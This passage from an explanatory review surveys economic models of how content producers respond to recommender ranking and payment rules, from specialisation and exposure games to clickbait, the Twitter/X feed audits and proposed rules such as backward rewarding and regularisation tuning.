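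Producers can keep this profit because they no longer all compete in the same genre. The item closer to cooking wins one user, and the item closer to politics wins the other. When everyone makes the same genre, competition on quality always reduces profit to zero. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare this contrast to the difference between markets for identical and differentiated goods. Profit per producer still approaches zero as the number of producers grows, because they all share the same users.

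Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether specialisation is good for users overall. Users get content closer to their tastes, but producers have less reason to make it well. When there is only one genre, that genre maximises the product of the values users get from it, which is a compromise between a high total and an even distribution.

They also estimated the threshold using the tastes of 943 people in MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. The threshold was generally lower when the recommender used more numbers to describe each person. A platform could therefore encourage specialisation just by using a more detailed model of its users. The exercise used real data on users' tastes but not on producers' behaviour.

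### Randomness and the pull of the average

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, also use vectors and dot products, but they fix the length of every item's vector at 1. Producers choose a genre and compete for exposure, with no production cost. Without the fixed length, they could keep increasing their exposure by making their vectors longer. The model therefore doesn't cover quality, but Hron and colleagues use it to examine the ranker's randomness, which Jagadeesan and colleagues leave out.

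In these exposure games, the chance that a user sees an item is proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two items have scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the better match gets 88% of the exposure at a temperature of 0.1 and 55% at a temperature of 1. The randomness can represent a platform deliberately showing some items to learn how users respond (exploration), or people not always choosing the top result.

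Hron and colleagues find that more exploration hurts niche producers. When the temperature is high, meaning the algorithm explores more, a slightly better score brings slightly more exposure from every user. A producer therefore does best by raising the total score across all users, which means aiming at the average taste. When the temperature is low, a producer gains nothing from a better score with users who already see the item or have no chance of seeing it. With enough producers, some then settle near particular groups of users and lean towards users their rivals might take.

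Hron and colleagues checked this in simulations with MovieLens and LastFM, a dataset of music listening. With 10 or 100 producers, a temperature of 1 was high enough to make them all converge on the average taste. Lower temperatures produced more varied content. The simulations looked for sets of items that no producer would want to change slightly, which is a weaker condition than a full equilibrium. Some exposure games have no equilibrium in which each producer sticks to a single item, although a mixed equilibrium, in which producers can choose between items at random, always exists.

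Randomness favours content with broader appeal in both models, but its effect on the supply of content depends on what producers would otherwise make. Ben Basat and colleagues found that it could improve supply in their game, where the alternative was two pages on the same topic and a mixed page served people who otherwise had nothing. In an exposure game where producers already cover several niches, moving them all towards the average removes variety.

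### How much users can lose when they see several items

Some of these models show that users can lose a great deal from competition between producers. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) identifies conditions that limit the loss. In its model, the platform shows each user the *K* items that match them best, with match scores between 0 and 1. The user then picks the one with the highest sum of match score and a random term, which represents things the platform can't predict, such as mood. Each creator's reward is the satisfaction users get from that creator's items, so the model rewards engagement instead of exposure.

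Yao and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is always below 2, so users get more than half of the best possible welfare. This limit falls as the platform shows more items or users' choices become noisier. It is roughly 1 + 1/((1 + ν) log *K*) when the noise level ν and the number of items shown *K* are both large. At a noise level of 0.1, the exact limit falls only from 2 with one item to 1.84 with five. At a noise level of 1, their formula gives 1.28 for 10 items and 1.14 for 100.

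Part of this improvement comes from giving users more items to choose from, not from changes in what creators make. A larger selection is more likely to include something that suits a user's mood, and the welfare measure counts this as a benefit. At a noise level of 1, welfare would be 2.30 for a user with 10 completely irrelevant items and 3.30 for a user with 10 perfect matches. The price of anarchy could therefore never be more than 1.43, even if every creator made irrelevant content, so a value close to 1 doesn't mean that creators are making nearly the best content they could.

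The result also depends on how creators are paid. Suppose a platform shows each user one item, and two creators can each make a general or a specialist item. There are 100 casual users who get a value of 0.05 from a general item and nothing from a specialist one, and 20 enthusiasts who get 1 from a specialist item and nothing from a general one. If creators are paid for exposure, both make general items, because each then reaches at least 50 people and a specialist item would reach only 20. Total welfare is 100 × 0.05 = 5, but one item of each kind would raise it to 25. If creators are paid for engagement instead, a creator sharing the casual users earns only 2.5 and would earn 20 by switching to a specialist item.

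As the casual users' benefit approaches zero, the ratio between the best outcome and the exposure outcome grows without limit. Yao and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that exposure payments can be arbitrarily bad for users. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover the models of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, Jagadeesan and colleagues, or Hron and colleagues, in which producers want exposure. It also doesn't cover payment pools that platforms divide by share of views, such as YouTube's pool for Shorts.

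The guarantee also assumes that engagement equals satisfaction, so it doesn't cover gaming that raises engagement but makes users worse off. And because it treats every item a creator could make as free to produce, it doesn't show whether the payments would cover the cost of good work.

### Producers who don't know the rule

The most obvious objection to these models is that real producers don't know the ranking rule or compute equilibria. Hron and colleagues accept much of this. They consider full control their least realistic assumption, because a creator can change a video but usually can't tell how the change will move its vector. YouTube creators can't see users' vectors either, but they do have detailed data about their audience, including where it comes from and what keeps it watching, and they can copy what works for others. Hron and colleagues conclude that assuming full knowledge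 and control is imperfect but not unreasonable for creators with strong financial motives.

*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) gives a different reason for assuming that publishers know the ranking function. Under this assumption, any difference in the results comes from the function and not from publishers' mistaken beliefs about it. This is a good reason to make the assumption when comparing rankers, but not when predicting what publishers will do.

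Secrecy about the ranking rule could also make content more alike, even where the specialisation models predict variety. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes work by Raifer and colleagues on rankers whose scores rise up to some point and then fall, as they might when a publisher keeps adding a query's words to a page. If publishers don't know where the peak is, one equilibrium is for them to imitate the pages that previously ranked highest. This is a minimax regret equilibrium, in which each publisher chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

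*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that authors competing under the probability ranking principle will gradually reach an equilibrium, without calculating it in advance, if they keep making changes that improve their own results. This is consistent with Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's cycle, which depends on items that partly satisfy several users, because each author in the 2018 model writes about a single topic.

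Convergence can also fail if publishers care about more than their ranking. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) models publishers who want to rank first but also want to stay close to their original documents. Under the probability ranking principle, the learning process often fails to reach an equilibrium in which each publisher keeps one document, and the paper shows that this instability harms users in the long run. It proposes more stable ranking functions, though these can involve a trade-off between publishers' welfare and users'.

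Yao and colleagues avoid the question of convergence by assuming only that creators learn without regret. This means that, over time, a creator earns on average at least as much as they would have by always making the single item that was best in hindsight. Creators can achieve this by trial and error, seeing only what their own items earned. Average welfare over the whole period then stays within nearly the same limit as before, even if creators never stop changing what they make, and the difference disappears as their regret falls. The guarantee assumes that users' tastes and the ranker stay fixed, and it no longer applies if either changes faster than creators can learn.

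## Models of clickbait and quality under engagement ranking

Yao and colleagues' guarantee for users doesn't cover clickbait, because it treats engagement as satisfaction. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models producers who can raise engagement either by improving their content or by gaming the metric. Gaming in this model harms users. For example, a producer might make a post more insulting to provoke replies, or make a video harder to stop watching once it is no longer worthwhile.

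The game has four stages:

1. Each producer makes one item, choosing how much quality and how much gaming to put into it, and pays for both.
2. A user arrives. Users can differ in how much gaming they tolerate, and producers don't know which kind of user will come.
3. The platform knows the user's tolerance. It rules out any item worth less to the user than their outside option (whatever else they could be doing, which counts as 0) and shows the highest-scoring item that remains.
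4. The user consumes the item if it is worth at least as much as the outside option.

A producer earns 1 if the platform shows their item and pays the production cost whether or not it is shown. Gaming is the cheaper way to increase engagement from a user who would consume the item anyway.

Immorlica and colleagues compare ranking items by engagement, ranking them by quality, and choosing at random among those the user would accept. Ranking by quality is an idealised benchmark, since a platform usually can't observe quality directly.

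### A small case with free gaming

Suppose two producers compete for a user whose utility is 1 + quality − gaming. Engagement is quality + gaming, each unit of quality costs 1, and gaming is free.

Under engagement ranking, each producer adds gaming until the user's utility is 0, because gaming takes no effort and increases engagement. An item of quality *q* therefore has gaming of 1 + *q* and engagement of 1 + 2*q*. The better item still wins, but only because its quality lets the producer add more gaming before the user leaves. In equilibrium, each producer picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, and the higher of the two qualities averages 2/3.

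Under quality ranking, producers compete on quality in the same way but have no reason to game the ranking. Under random ranking, nobody makes an effort because it doesn't improve their chances.

| Ranking rule | Quality of the item shown | Gaming | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

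Engagement ranking produces content as good as quality ranking does, but producers' gaming of the ranking cancels out everything the user would have gained from the content. The user would be better off with a randomly chosen item that nobody had put any effort into.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that random ranking gives users higher welfare than engagement ranking whenever all users have the same tolerance, gaming takes less effort than quality, and an item made without effort is worth something to users. If an effortless item has zero or negative value, users get zero utility under both rules. A friend's holiday photos could plausibly be worth something without effort, but investigative journalism less plausibly so.

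Immorlica and colleagues also model watch time, where gaming means making videos "moreish", so that people keep watching after they have stopped benefiting. In their examples with two groups of users, engagement ranking does better than random ranking when the groups' tolerances are fairly close and worse when they are far apart.

### Why good content is also gamed

In this model, items with more clickbait have at least as much quality as items with less, so producers do not split into some who specialise in quality and others who specialise in clickbait.

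Suppose gaming now costs 0.5 a unit, and a producer plans an item with 0.5 units of quality and 1 unit of gaming. Its engagement is 1.5, it costs 1 to make, and it gives the user a utility of 0.5. If the producer replaces 0.25 units of quality with gaming, engagement stays at 1.5 and the cost falls to 0.875, but the user's utility falls to 0. Producers will keep making this swap until users are about to leave or there is no quality left to remove. Any item that has some quality therefore leaves users indifferent between staying and leaving, and a producer who wants to add more gaming has to add quality to keep them.

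The theorem holds in every equilibrium, provided that all users have the same tolerance and gaming costs something. If users differ in tolerance, quality rises with gaming along a separate curve for each level of tolerance, but it may not rise with gaming across all content taken together.

The argument relies heavily on users turning down content that isn't worth their time. Immorlica and colleagues assume that users can judge an item perfectly before consuming it, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Clickbait often works because people can't tell what they will get. If users couldn't judge items at all beforehand, producers in this model would put all their effort into gaming as long as it took less effort than quality.

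### When gaming costs more

Immorlica and colleagues prove that raising the cost of gaming can lower the average quality of what users consume. The table below applies their equilibrium formulas to the small case and varies the cost of gaming. The last row falls outside their theorem, which covers only cases where gaming costs less than quality.

| Cost of a unit of gaming | Quality of the item shown | Gaming | User's utility |
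|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| More than 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Quality falls because gaming uses up part of what producers are willing to spend. A producer will spend at most 1, the value of the exposure. When gaming is free, the producer can spend all of that on quality. When gaming costs 0.5 per unit, an item of quality *q* costs *q* + 0.5(1 + *q*), so the producer reaches the limit at a quality of 1/3.

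The theorem holds for any number of producers if all users have the same tolerance and the exposure is worth at least the effort needed to make an otherwise effortless item acceptable. Under the same conditions, engagement ranking gives users lower average quality than quality ranking does, unless gaming takes no effort, in which case average quality is the same under both.

But users can be better off even when quality is lower. As the cost of gaming rises from 0 to 0.90, gaming falls by more than quality does, and users' utility rises from 0 to 0.27. The same formulas imply that utility rises with the cost of gaming whenever effortless content has some value. If gaming costs more than quality, producers stop gaming and the result is the same as under quality ranking. This change is sudden because the example's costs are linear, and it would probably be more gradual if producers' costs varied.

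### How engagement ranking can lose engagement

For any fixed set of items, engagement ranking gets the most engagement possible. Once producers respond, however, it can get less engagement than quality ranking, because it can split the audience into groups that are each worth less to a producer.

Suppose again that gaming takes no effort, but half of users tolerate almost none of it, while the other half are more tolerant and lose two units of utility for each unit of gaming. An item with enough gaming to win the tolerant users will drive the others away. In the equilibrium Immorlica and colleagues describe, each of the two producers targets one group at random. Since neither group is more than half the audience, producers never choose a quality above 0.5. A quarter of the time, both producers target the tolerant group, and the intolerant users find nothing they want to consume.

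In this case, average engagement works out to 0.41 and average quality to 0.20, counting users who consume nothing as 0. Under quality ranking, both producers compete for everyone, and both averages are 0.67.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Their proof assumes two producers, gaming that takes no effort, and many groups of users with carefully spaced tolerances for gaming, though their numerical estimates suggest that two groups are enough. The groups have to differ enough that one item can't easily serve several of them, but none can be so tolerant that producers gain a lot of engagement from gaming alone. If all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking always gets at least as much engagement as quality ranking. The theorem doesn't show that platforms typically lose engagement by ranking on it.

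It may give advertising-funded platforms a commercial reason to consider quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that even noisy quality ranking, based on occasional user feedback, might be worthwhile. Platforms can also influence supply by changing the rewards they offer producers.

### Should the platform publish its metric?

Immorlica and colleagues use the result about the effort gaming takes to argue for transparency. Producers who can't see the metric have to work out how to game it. Publishing the metric removes that work, which makes gaming easier and, by the theorem, raises the average quality of what users consume. The researchers conclude that Twitter may have improved the quality of what people read by publishing its algorithm in 2023, and they encourage other platforms to publish theirs.

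The premise is reasonable, given how quickly marketers turned X's published weights into posting advice. But the theorem is a weak argument for publishing if the aim is to make users better off. In the small case, making gaming easier improves content quality but leaves users worse off. And when users differ, quality can still be low even if gaming takes no effort. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with *N* groups of users in which quality under engagement ranking is at most 1/*N*, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking.

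It is also unclear whether secrecy increases the effort needed for each unit of gaming. A producer does most of the work of figuring out a metric once, and can then use that knowledge on every later item. Secrecy may also discourage investment in quality, because producers can't tell which improvements will raise their ranking.

The case for keeping a ranking algorithm secret is strongest when users can't judge content until after the platform has counted their engagement. *After One-Click Video* describes producers who study what a recommendation algorithm values and target the cover and first three seconds of a video, which determine how it does in trial viewing. This kind of gaming doesn't require much quality, so making it easier could produce more gaming without improving quality.

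Secrecy would help most if it made gaming take more effort than quality, as in the last row of the table. That seems unlikely for misleading titles, which are easy to write without knowing the exact weights, but it might happen for more technical tricks that depend on details of the ranker. Hiding the rule can also leave a platform unable to predict how producers will respond, as Immorlica and colleagues note, citing Ghalme and colleagues' work on opacity. Secrecy can lower quality in the model, but this doesn't settle whether platforms should publish their metrics.

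### Angry tweets and favourites

Immorlica and colleagues tested whether gaming and quality rise together on Twitter, using data from an audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Users answered questions about the top ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Immorlica and colleagues count 1,730 participants, while Milli and colleagues report 806 users, probably because users could take part in up to four waves.

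Immorlica and colleagues measured gaming by readers' ratings, from 0 to 4, of how angry a tweet's author seemed, and quality by the number of favourites (likes) the tweet received. They calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if angrier tweets always have more favourites and 0 if anger and favourites are unrelated.

| Feed | All tweets | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
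| Engagement-ranked | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Chronological | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant except the one for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. They are all weak, which Immorlica and colleagues suggest may be because participants used the anger scale differently.

The model predicts this positive correlation, but there is a simpler explanation. If anger makes people more likely to press the like button, angry tweets will have more favourites even if they are no better than other tweets. Favourites are a form of engagement, so they are hard to use as an independent measure of quality. Immorlica and colleagues also found positive correlations for many other emotions, including pleasant ones that don't fit the model's definition of gaming. These correlations seem more likely to reflect a general tendency for emotional tweets to get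 likes than producers adding quality to make up for gaming.

Other research also gives reason to doubt that favourites measure quality. ScienceBlog's *Lower Quality News Gets More Clicks Across Platforms* describes an analysis by Mosleh, Allen and Rand of nearly 11 million posts with news links on seven platforms, including X. When the same user shared several links, the lower-quality news got more engagement.

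Gaming is also difficult to measure. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) compared four automated clickbait detectors, which agreed on a classification only 47% of the time. In two other studies, clickbait headlines didn't make people more curious than ordinary ones did.

Even with perfect measures of quality and gaming, a correlation between them at one point in time wouldn't show that producers add quality so that users will put up with more gaming. A large news organisation might, for example, have both better reporters and more aggressive headline writers. To test the mechanism, researchers would need to change the ranking rule or how difficult gaming is, and see whether producers changed quality and gaming together.

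### What users say they want

The audit is better evidence on a different part of the model, the gap between what people engage with and what they value. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect each participant's engagement-ranked tweets before the participant could see them. They mixed these with the chronological tweets in random order and asked the participant about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

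Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). The difference was 0.75 for political tweets. The feed also contained more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and its political tweets made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17.

Participants nevertheless liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and preferred the chronological feed only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The audit therefore supports the idea that engagement and satisfaction can diverge, particularly in politics, but it doesn't support the model's more extreme case, in which gaming cancels everything users gain. It also doesn't test the theorem about random ranking, because a chronological feed shows tweets from accounts that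 users chose to follow.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked ones, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore also an imperfect measure of quality, at least if quality includes some benefit to public debate. But the pool was small, and Milli and colleagues note that a platform could choose from many more tweets, perhaps including civil ones from the other side.

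Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared their algorithmic feeds with posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests this may happen because Democrats in particular reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts. This explanation is consistent with the heavy weight X has given to replies, but it still needs a causal test.

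All of this evidence concerns only how algorithms sort existing posts. Milli and colleagues point out that if Twitter's users had learned to write what the algorithm rewards, the chronological feed would contain more of it too, so the difference between the two feeds would understate the algorithm's full effect. Researchers have looked more directly for changes in what producers make by studying the political slant of newspapers after Facebook changed its feed.

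## Ranking and payment rules designed for producers who respond

A platform that expects producers to respond to its ranking can plan for this by changing how it pays them, how it divides exposure among them, how quickly its ranker learns, or what it tells them about demand. Researchers have studied most of these approaches only in theory or simulation, and each requires information the platform may not have.

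### Paying less for crowded topics

*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that paying producers more when their content suits users better can fill a platform with content on one topic. The paper studies payment rules that are merit-based and monotone. Under a merit-based rule, a more relevant item never earns less than a less relevant one, and nobody earns more because a rival has improved. Under a monotone rule, the total paid to all producers never falls when one of them becomes more relevant. Paying by views and paying by engagement both have these properties.

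Suppose 100 producers serve 200 users. A popular topic interests 101 users, and each of the other 99 wants a different niche topic. A producer alone in a niche reaches one user, while 100 producers sharing the popular topic reach an average of 1.01 each. Everyone therefore makes the popular content, and 99 users get nothing. Yao and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium under any merit-based, monotone rule. In large markets of this kind, users get at most about *K*/(*K* + 1) of the possible benefit when the platform shows *K* items, which is half with one item and five-sixths with five. With one item, this is about the minimum that they guarantee under engagement payments.

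The proposed alternative, backward rewarding, pays producers according to their rank and the scores of the items ranked below theirs. In a simple version, a platform that shows *K* items pays the producer of each one the difference between its score and the score of the item ranked *K* + 1. A producer therefore earns little for an item that many others could replace.

In the earlier three-producer example, topic A had 80 readers and topic B had 20 after the feed changed. All three producers ended up on A. Suppose the platform shows each reader two items, and an item scores 1 for readers of its topic and 0 for everyone else.

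| Producers' choices | Pay by share of readers | Backward rewarding | Total benefit to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three on A | 26⅔ each | 0 each | 160 |
| Two on A, one on B | 40 each on A, 20 on B | 80 each on A, 20 on B | 180 |

When pay depends on the share of readers, the producer on B gains by moving to A. Under backward rewarding, the producer stays on B because moving would put three equally good items on A, which would raise the third-best score to 1, and nobody would earn anything.

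The producer would lose 20 by moving, the same amount readers would lose. Yao and colleagues prove more generally that if payments reflect how much attention users give each rank, any change a producer makes affects its profit and total welfare (users' benefit minus production costs) by the same amount. Producers who keep making profitable changes eventually reach an equilibrium, and at least one equilibrium has the highest possible total welfare. The Shapley mediator belongs to the same family of rules.

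Other equilibria can be much worse. In the earlier case of a versatile publisher and a specialist, there are 50 readers on each topic and one item per reader. The versatile publisher scores 1 on A and 0.99 on B, and the specialist scores 0.98 on A and 0.01 on B. If the versatile publisher is on A and the specialist is on B, the versatile publisher earns 50 and would earn 49 by moving to B. The specialist earns 0.5 and would earn nothing on A. Neither has a reason to move, so total welfare stays at 50.5, although it would be 98.5 if they swapped topics.

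Backward rewarding also makes income easy to lose. In the table, both producers on A lose all of theirs if a third makes something equally good, even if they were on A first.

To use the rule, a platform needs accurate match scores, including scores for items it doesn't show, and an estimate of how attention falls with rank. Yao and colleagues leave noisy scores and limited budgets to future work. They tested backward rewarding only in simulations with ten producers, where it generally gave higher welfare than paying by views or engagement. Most of the gain went to users with less common tastes. The advantage shrank when producers found it hard to leave their usual kind of content.

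### A three-week trial on a video platform

A simpler approach is to give under-served users more weight in creators' rewards. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that creators make small changes and keep those that leave them better off. In one simulation, five creators serve five users, one with central tastes and four with more distinctive ones. Some creators get stuck near the central user because a small step towards anyone else would leave them worse off. When the platform halves the reward for serving the central user, the creators spread out and serve the neglected users.

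Their algorithm repeats this adjustment automatically. It measures how satisfied each group of users is and multiplies the group's weight by exp(−α × satisfaction), where α sets the size of the adjustment. After rescaling, weight has shifted from satisfied groups to dissatisfied ones. The platform can apply the weights to creators' pay. If it has little control over pay, it can instead choose from a longer list of candidate videos for under-served users, so that more creators reach them. The longer list worked best in the simulations with artificial data.

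Yao and colleagues also tried the approach for three weeks on an unnamed leading short-video platform. They measured satisfaction by likes per impression and report statistically significant gains in engagement and content diversity. This is the closest any of these proposals has come to a test on a live platform, but it is limited evidence that creators changed what they make. Three weeks is a short time for them to do so, and a longer candidate list can change which existing videos people see even if creators do nothing.

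Across hundreds of topics, the researchers also found a correlation of 0.2 between the exposure the platform gave a topic and the number of videos creators made about it. They take this as a sign that the platform can influence creators. But a topic with more videos would probably get more exposure anyway. Likes are also an imperfect measure of satisfaction.

### One winner or many

*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* studies how a platform should divide exposure among producers who make the same kind of content and differ only in effort. Each of *n* equally able producers chooses a quality *q*, which takes *q*^β units of effort to make. The platform ranks the items by quality and gives each rank a fixed share of the exposure. If every rank got the same share, producers would have no reason to make an effort.

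At one extreme, the best item gets all the exposure. At the other, every item except the worst gets an equal share. With three producers, the paper's formulas give:

| β | Average quality of all items: winner takes all | Average quality of all items: all but last share | Quality users see: winner takes all | Quality users see: all but last share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
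| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Producers spend the same amount on average under both rules. Since the last item gets nothing, competition pushes each producer's average cost up to their average reward, which is a third of the exposure. When the winner takes all, producers randomise between many cheap items and a few expensive ones, whereas their spending is more even when all but the last share the exposure. More even spending produces a higher average quality if β is above 1, so that doubling quality more than doubles the cost, and a lower one if β is below 1.

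Which of the two rules is better therefore depends on the shape of production costs only if the platform cares about the average quality of everything producers make, perhaps to protect its reputation. If it cares about the quality users see, winner-takes-all is best for any β. The two goals can conflict sharply. With 100 producers and β = 2, moving from a rule where all but the last producer share to winner-takes-all lowers average quality from 0.10 to 0.02 but raises the quality users see from 0.10 to 0.67.

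A platform that cares about both should give the last item nothing, the middle items equal shares, and the first item at least as much as any middle item. It has to know how quickly costs rise with quality to find the exact shares. It also has to rank items by true quality, which clicks may not measure. The paper's results are entirely theoretical.

### Better matching, fewer videos

In the contest model, each producer makes one item. In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead hold each creator's subject and quality fixed and let creators choose how often to post. They find that more accurate matching can lead creators to post less.

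Suppose two creators compete for 100 viewers, and making a video costs as much as one viewer is worth. One creator suits the viewers and the other doesn't, so the platform favours the first by a ratio of *a* to 1 for each video. In equilibrium, each creator makes 100*a*/(1 + *a*)² videos.

| Ratio in favour of the better match | Viewers who get the better match | Total videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 |
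| 3 to 1 | 75% | 37.5 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 18 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 2 |

As the platform becomes more accurate, the better-matched creator gets nearly all the viewers without posting much, and the other creator gains little by posting more. Yao and colleagues prove that, with one group of similar users, greater accuracy always raises immediate satisfaction but, beyond some point, reduces the total number of videos. They find the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 users of varied tastes and 200 creators.

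They suggest adding some randomness to recommendations, mostly for users who like many creators and so lose little from a less exact match. In simulations, this raised welfare by more than 20% compared with almost fully accurate matching. But they define welfare as satisfaction plus half the volume of content, so the gain depends on how much an extra video is worth. A platform that already has more good videos than anyone can watch might gain nothing.

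Randomness may also affect what creators make. In Hron and colleagues' model, where creators choose their subject but not how often they post, randomness pulled them all towards the average taste. A platform that adds randomness could therefore get more videos but less variety. Neither model covers creators who can change both their subject and how often they post.

Several of the researchers work at Meta, and they report some evidence from Instagram. When its recommender sent more traffic to a group of creators, more of them were active each day and the group posted more. Sending more traffic to popular creators often reduced engagement from less prominent ones. Across creators, views and productivity had a statistically significant positive correlation, but this could partly be because creators who post more get more views. The size of these effects isn't public because a non-disclosure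 agreement covers the details.

The evidence suggests that exposure affects how much creators post, but it doesn't test whether more accurate matching reduces total posting. Yao and colleagues propose using their model to audit a recommender before launch, but they don't report using it on a live platform. The audit would require the platform to estimate how well each creator matches each user and how creators' costs rise as they post more.

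### Slow learning and low effort

All these rules depend on the platform being able to judge an item when it ranks it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that learns about an item only after recommending content for that round. The platform therefore chooses producers by their record, and producers benefit from good work only through future recommendations.

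Standard learning algorithms change their recommendations gradually, and often more slowly as data accumulate. This keeps a few results from changing the recommendations too much, but it also weakens the reward for effort. Suppose a recommendation is worth 1, effort *p* costs *p*², and producers value each round at 90% of the one before. With a learning rate of η, effort *p* raises a producer's chance of a recommendation by at most η*p* in each later round. Together, these increases are worth at most 9η*p* today, so no producer will choose an effort above 9η. If the learning rate after *t* rounds is 1/√*t*, a common choice, effort can be at most about 0.9 after 100 rounds and 0.09 after 10,000.

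Speeding up the learning is not an easy solution, because the competition may then have no equilibrium in which all producers follow the same fixed plan. Hu and colleagues instead add a punishment, in which the platform permanently stops recommending any producer whose work falls below a quality threshold.

With ten producers, a producer who meets the threshold has a one-in-ten chance of being recommended in the next round, which is worth 0.09 today. Producers will therefore give up as much as 0.09 to stay, which corresponds to an effort of 0.3. If the threshold is just below 0.3, every producer meets it in every round except the last, when staying has no further value. If the platform sets the threshold too high, producers do better by making no effort and accepting removal.

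The highest threshold worth meeting falls as the number of producers grows, because each can expect fewer recommendations. Hu and colleagues therefore also design a version that gives each producer its own standard and audience. If one producer could count on every user, an effort of nearly 0.95 would be worthwhile by the same calculation. Reserving audiences reduces direct competition and lets producers specialise.

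The platform has to see the quality of every item after each round, even if it didn't recommend that item, and it needs to know producers' costs and how much they value future income. A single measurement error could permanently remove a good producer. The work is theoretical, and Hu and colleagues don't report a trial.

### Producers who copy the ranker's mistakes

Platforms can also misjudge users' tastes, because they estimate them from limited, noisy data. To keep a few odd ratings from having too much influence, they often use regularisation, which shrinks the estimates. Stronger regularisation makes the estimates more stable but can bias them towards common tastes. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, show that this bias does more harm when producers respond.

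Suppose a user's true tastes are 0.8 for mainstream content and 0.6 for niche content, and the platform has nine ratings of mainstream items and one of a niche item. In Wang and colleagues' formula, regularisation of strength λ multiplies each estimate by *N*/(*N* + λ), where *N* is the number of ratings used for that estimate. If λ is 1 and the ratings contain no error, the estimates are 0.72 for mainstream content and 0.30 for niche content. The niche estimate is half the true value because it is based on a single rating.

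This does no harm when the platform has a fixed choice between a mainstream item and a niche one, since it still correctly picks the mainstream item. Regularisation even helps by making a noisy niche rating less likely to reverse the order. But if producers can mix the two kinds of content, they will aim for the platform's estimate of the user's tastes instead of the user's actual tastes. The user then gets an item worth 0.97, compared with 1 for a perfect match of the same length. If λ is 10, the item is worth only 0.88.

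Wang and colleagues simulated this with MovieLens ratings. The best regularisation strength was 0.8 when content was fixed and between 0.2 and 0.4 when ten producers responded. With Amazon video ratings, it was 0.4 or 0.5 when content was fixed and between 0.1 and 0.3 when producers responded. In their artificial market where users preferred niche content, weak regularisation was best whether or not producers responded.

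This remedy would be easy to apply because the platform only has to change one setting, but choosing the value is difficult. The usual test on stored data holds content fixed, so it would tend to favour too much regularisation. To find a better value, a platform would need a good model of how producers respond, or a trial long enough to observe their response. Wang and colleagues' evidence comes only from theory and simulation.

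### Telling producers about unmet demand

Producers may also neglect an audience because they don't know it exists. A platform can often predict which users would like a kind of content that nobody has made yet, while producers mostly see how people react to their own work. *Content Prompting* proposes that the platform suggest such content to a producer and promise a minimum audience for it.

Whether a producer accepts depends on how much they trust the platform. Suppose a creator gets 300 viewers for snorkelling videos and expects only 100 for scuba videos, but the platform promises 600 for scuba. In one version of the model, the creator averages the two scuba figures, weighting the promise by their trust in the platform. If trust is 0.3, the creator expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 600 = 250 viewers and stays with snorkelling. If trust is 0.5, the creator expects 350 and switches, assuming they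 think they would be equally good at both. The platform can build trust beforehand by promising the creator the audience they already get and then delivering it.

Creators can also underestimate their own ability. The platform may then have to lead them through a series of related subjects, each making them more confident about the next. The platform also has to coordinate its prompts. If two creators would each be better at the other's subject, prompting them one at a time would leave both on the same subject for a while and neglect the other subject's audience.

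In small simulations, prompting raised users' average benefit over the whole period by about 3% to 11%, compared with a platform that adjusted its recommendations but sent no prompts. These gains assume that the platform knows a lot, including how good each producer would be at making things they have never made, what producers believe about themselves and their audience, and how much producers trust the platform.

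The model also assumes that a producer's reward equals the benefit to users. When the two differ, information alone may not be enough. In the earlier example, the producer who left topic B already knew that it had 20 readers, but would still have earned more on A.

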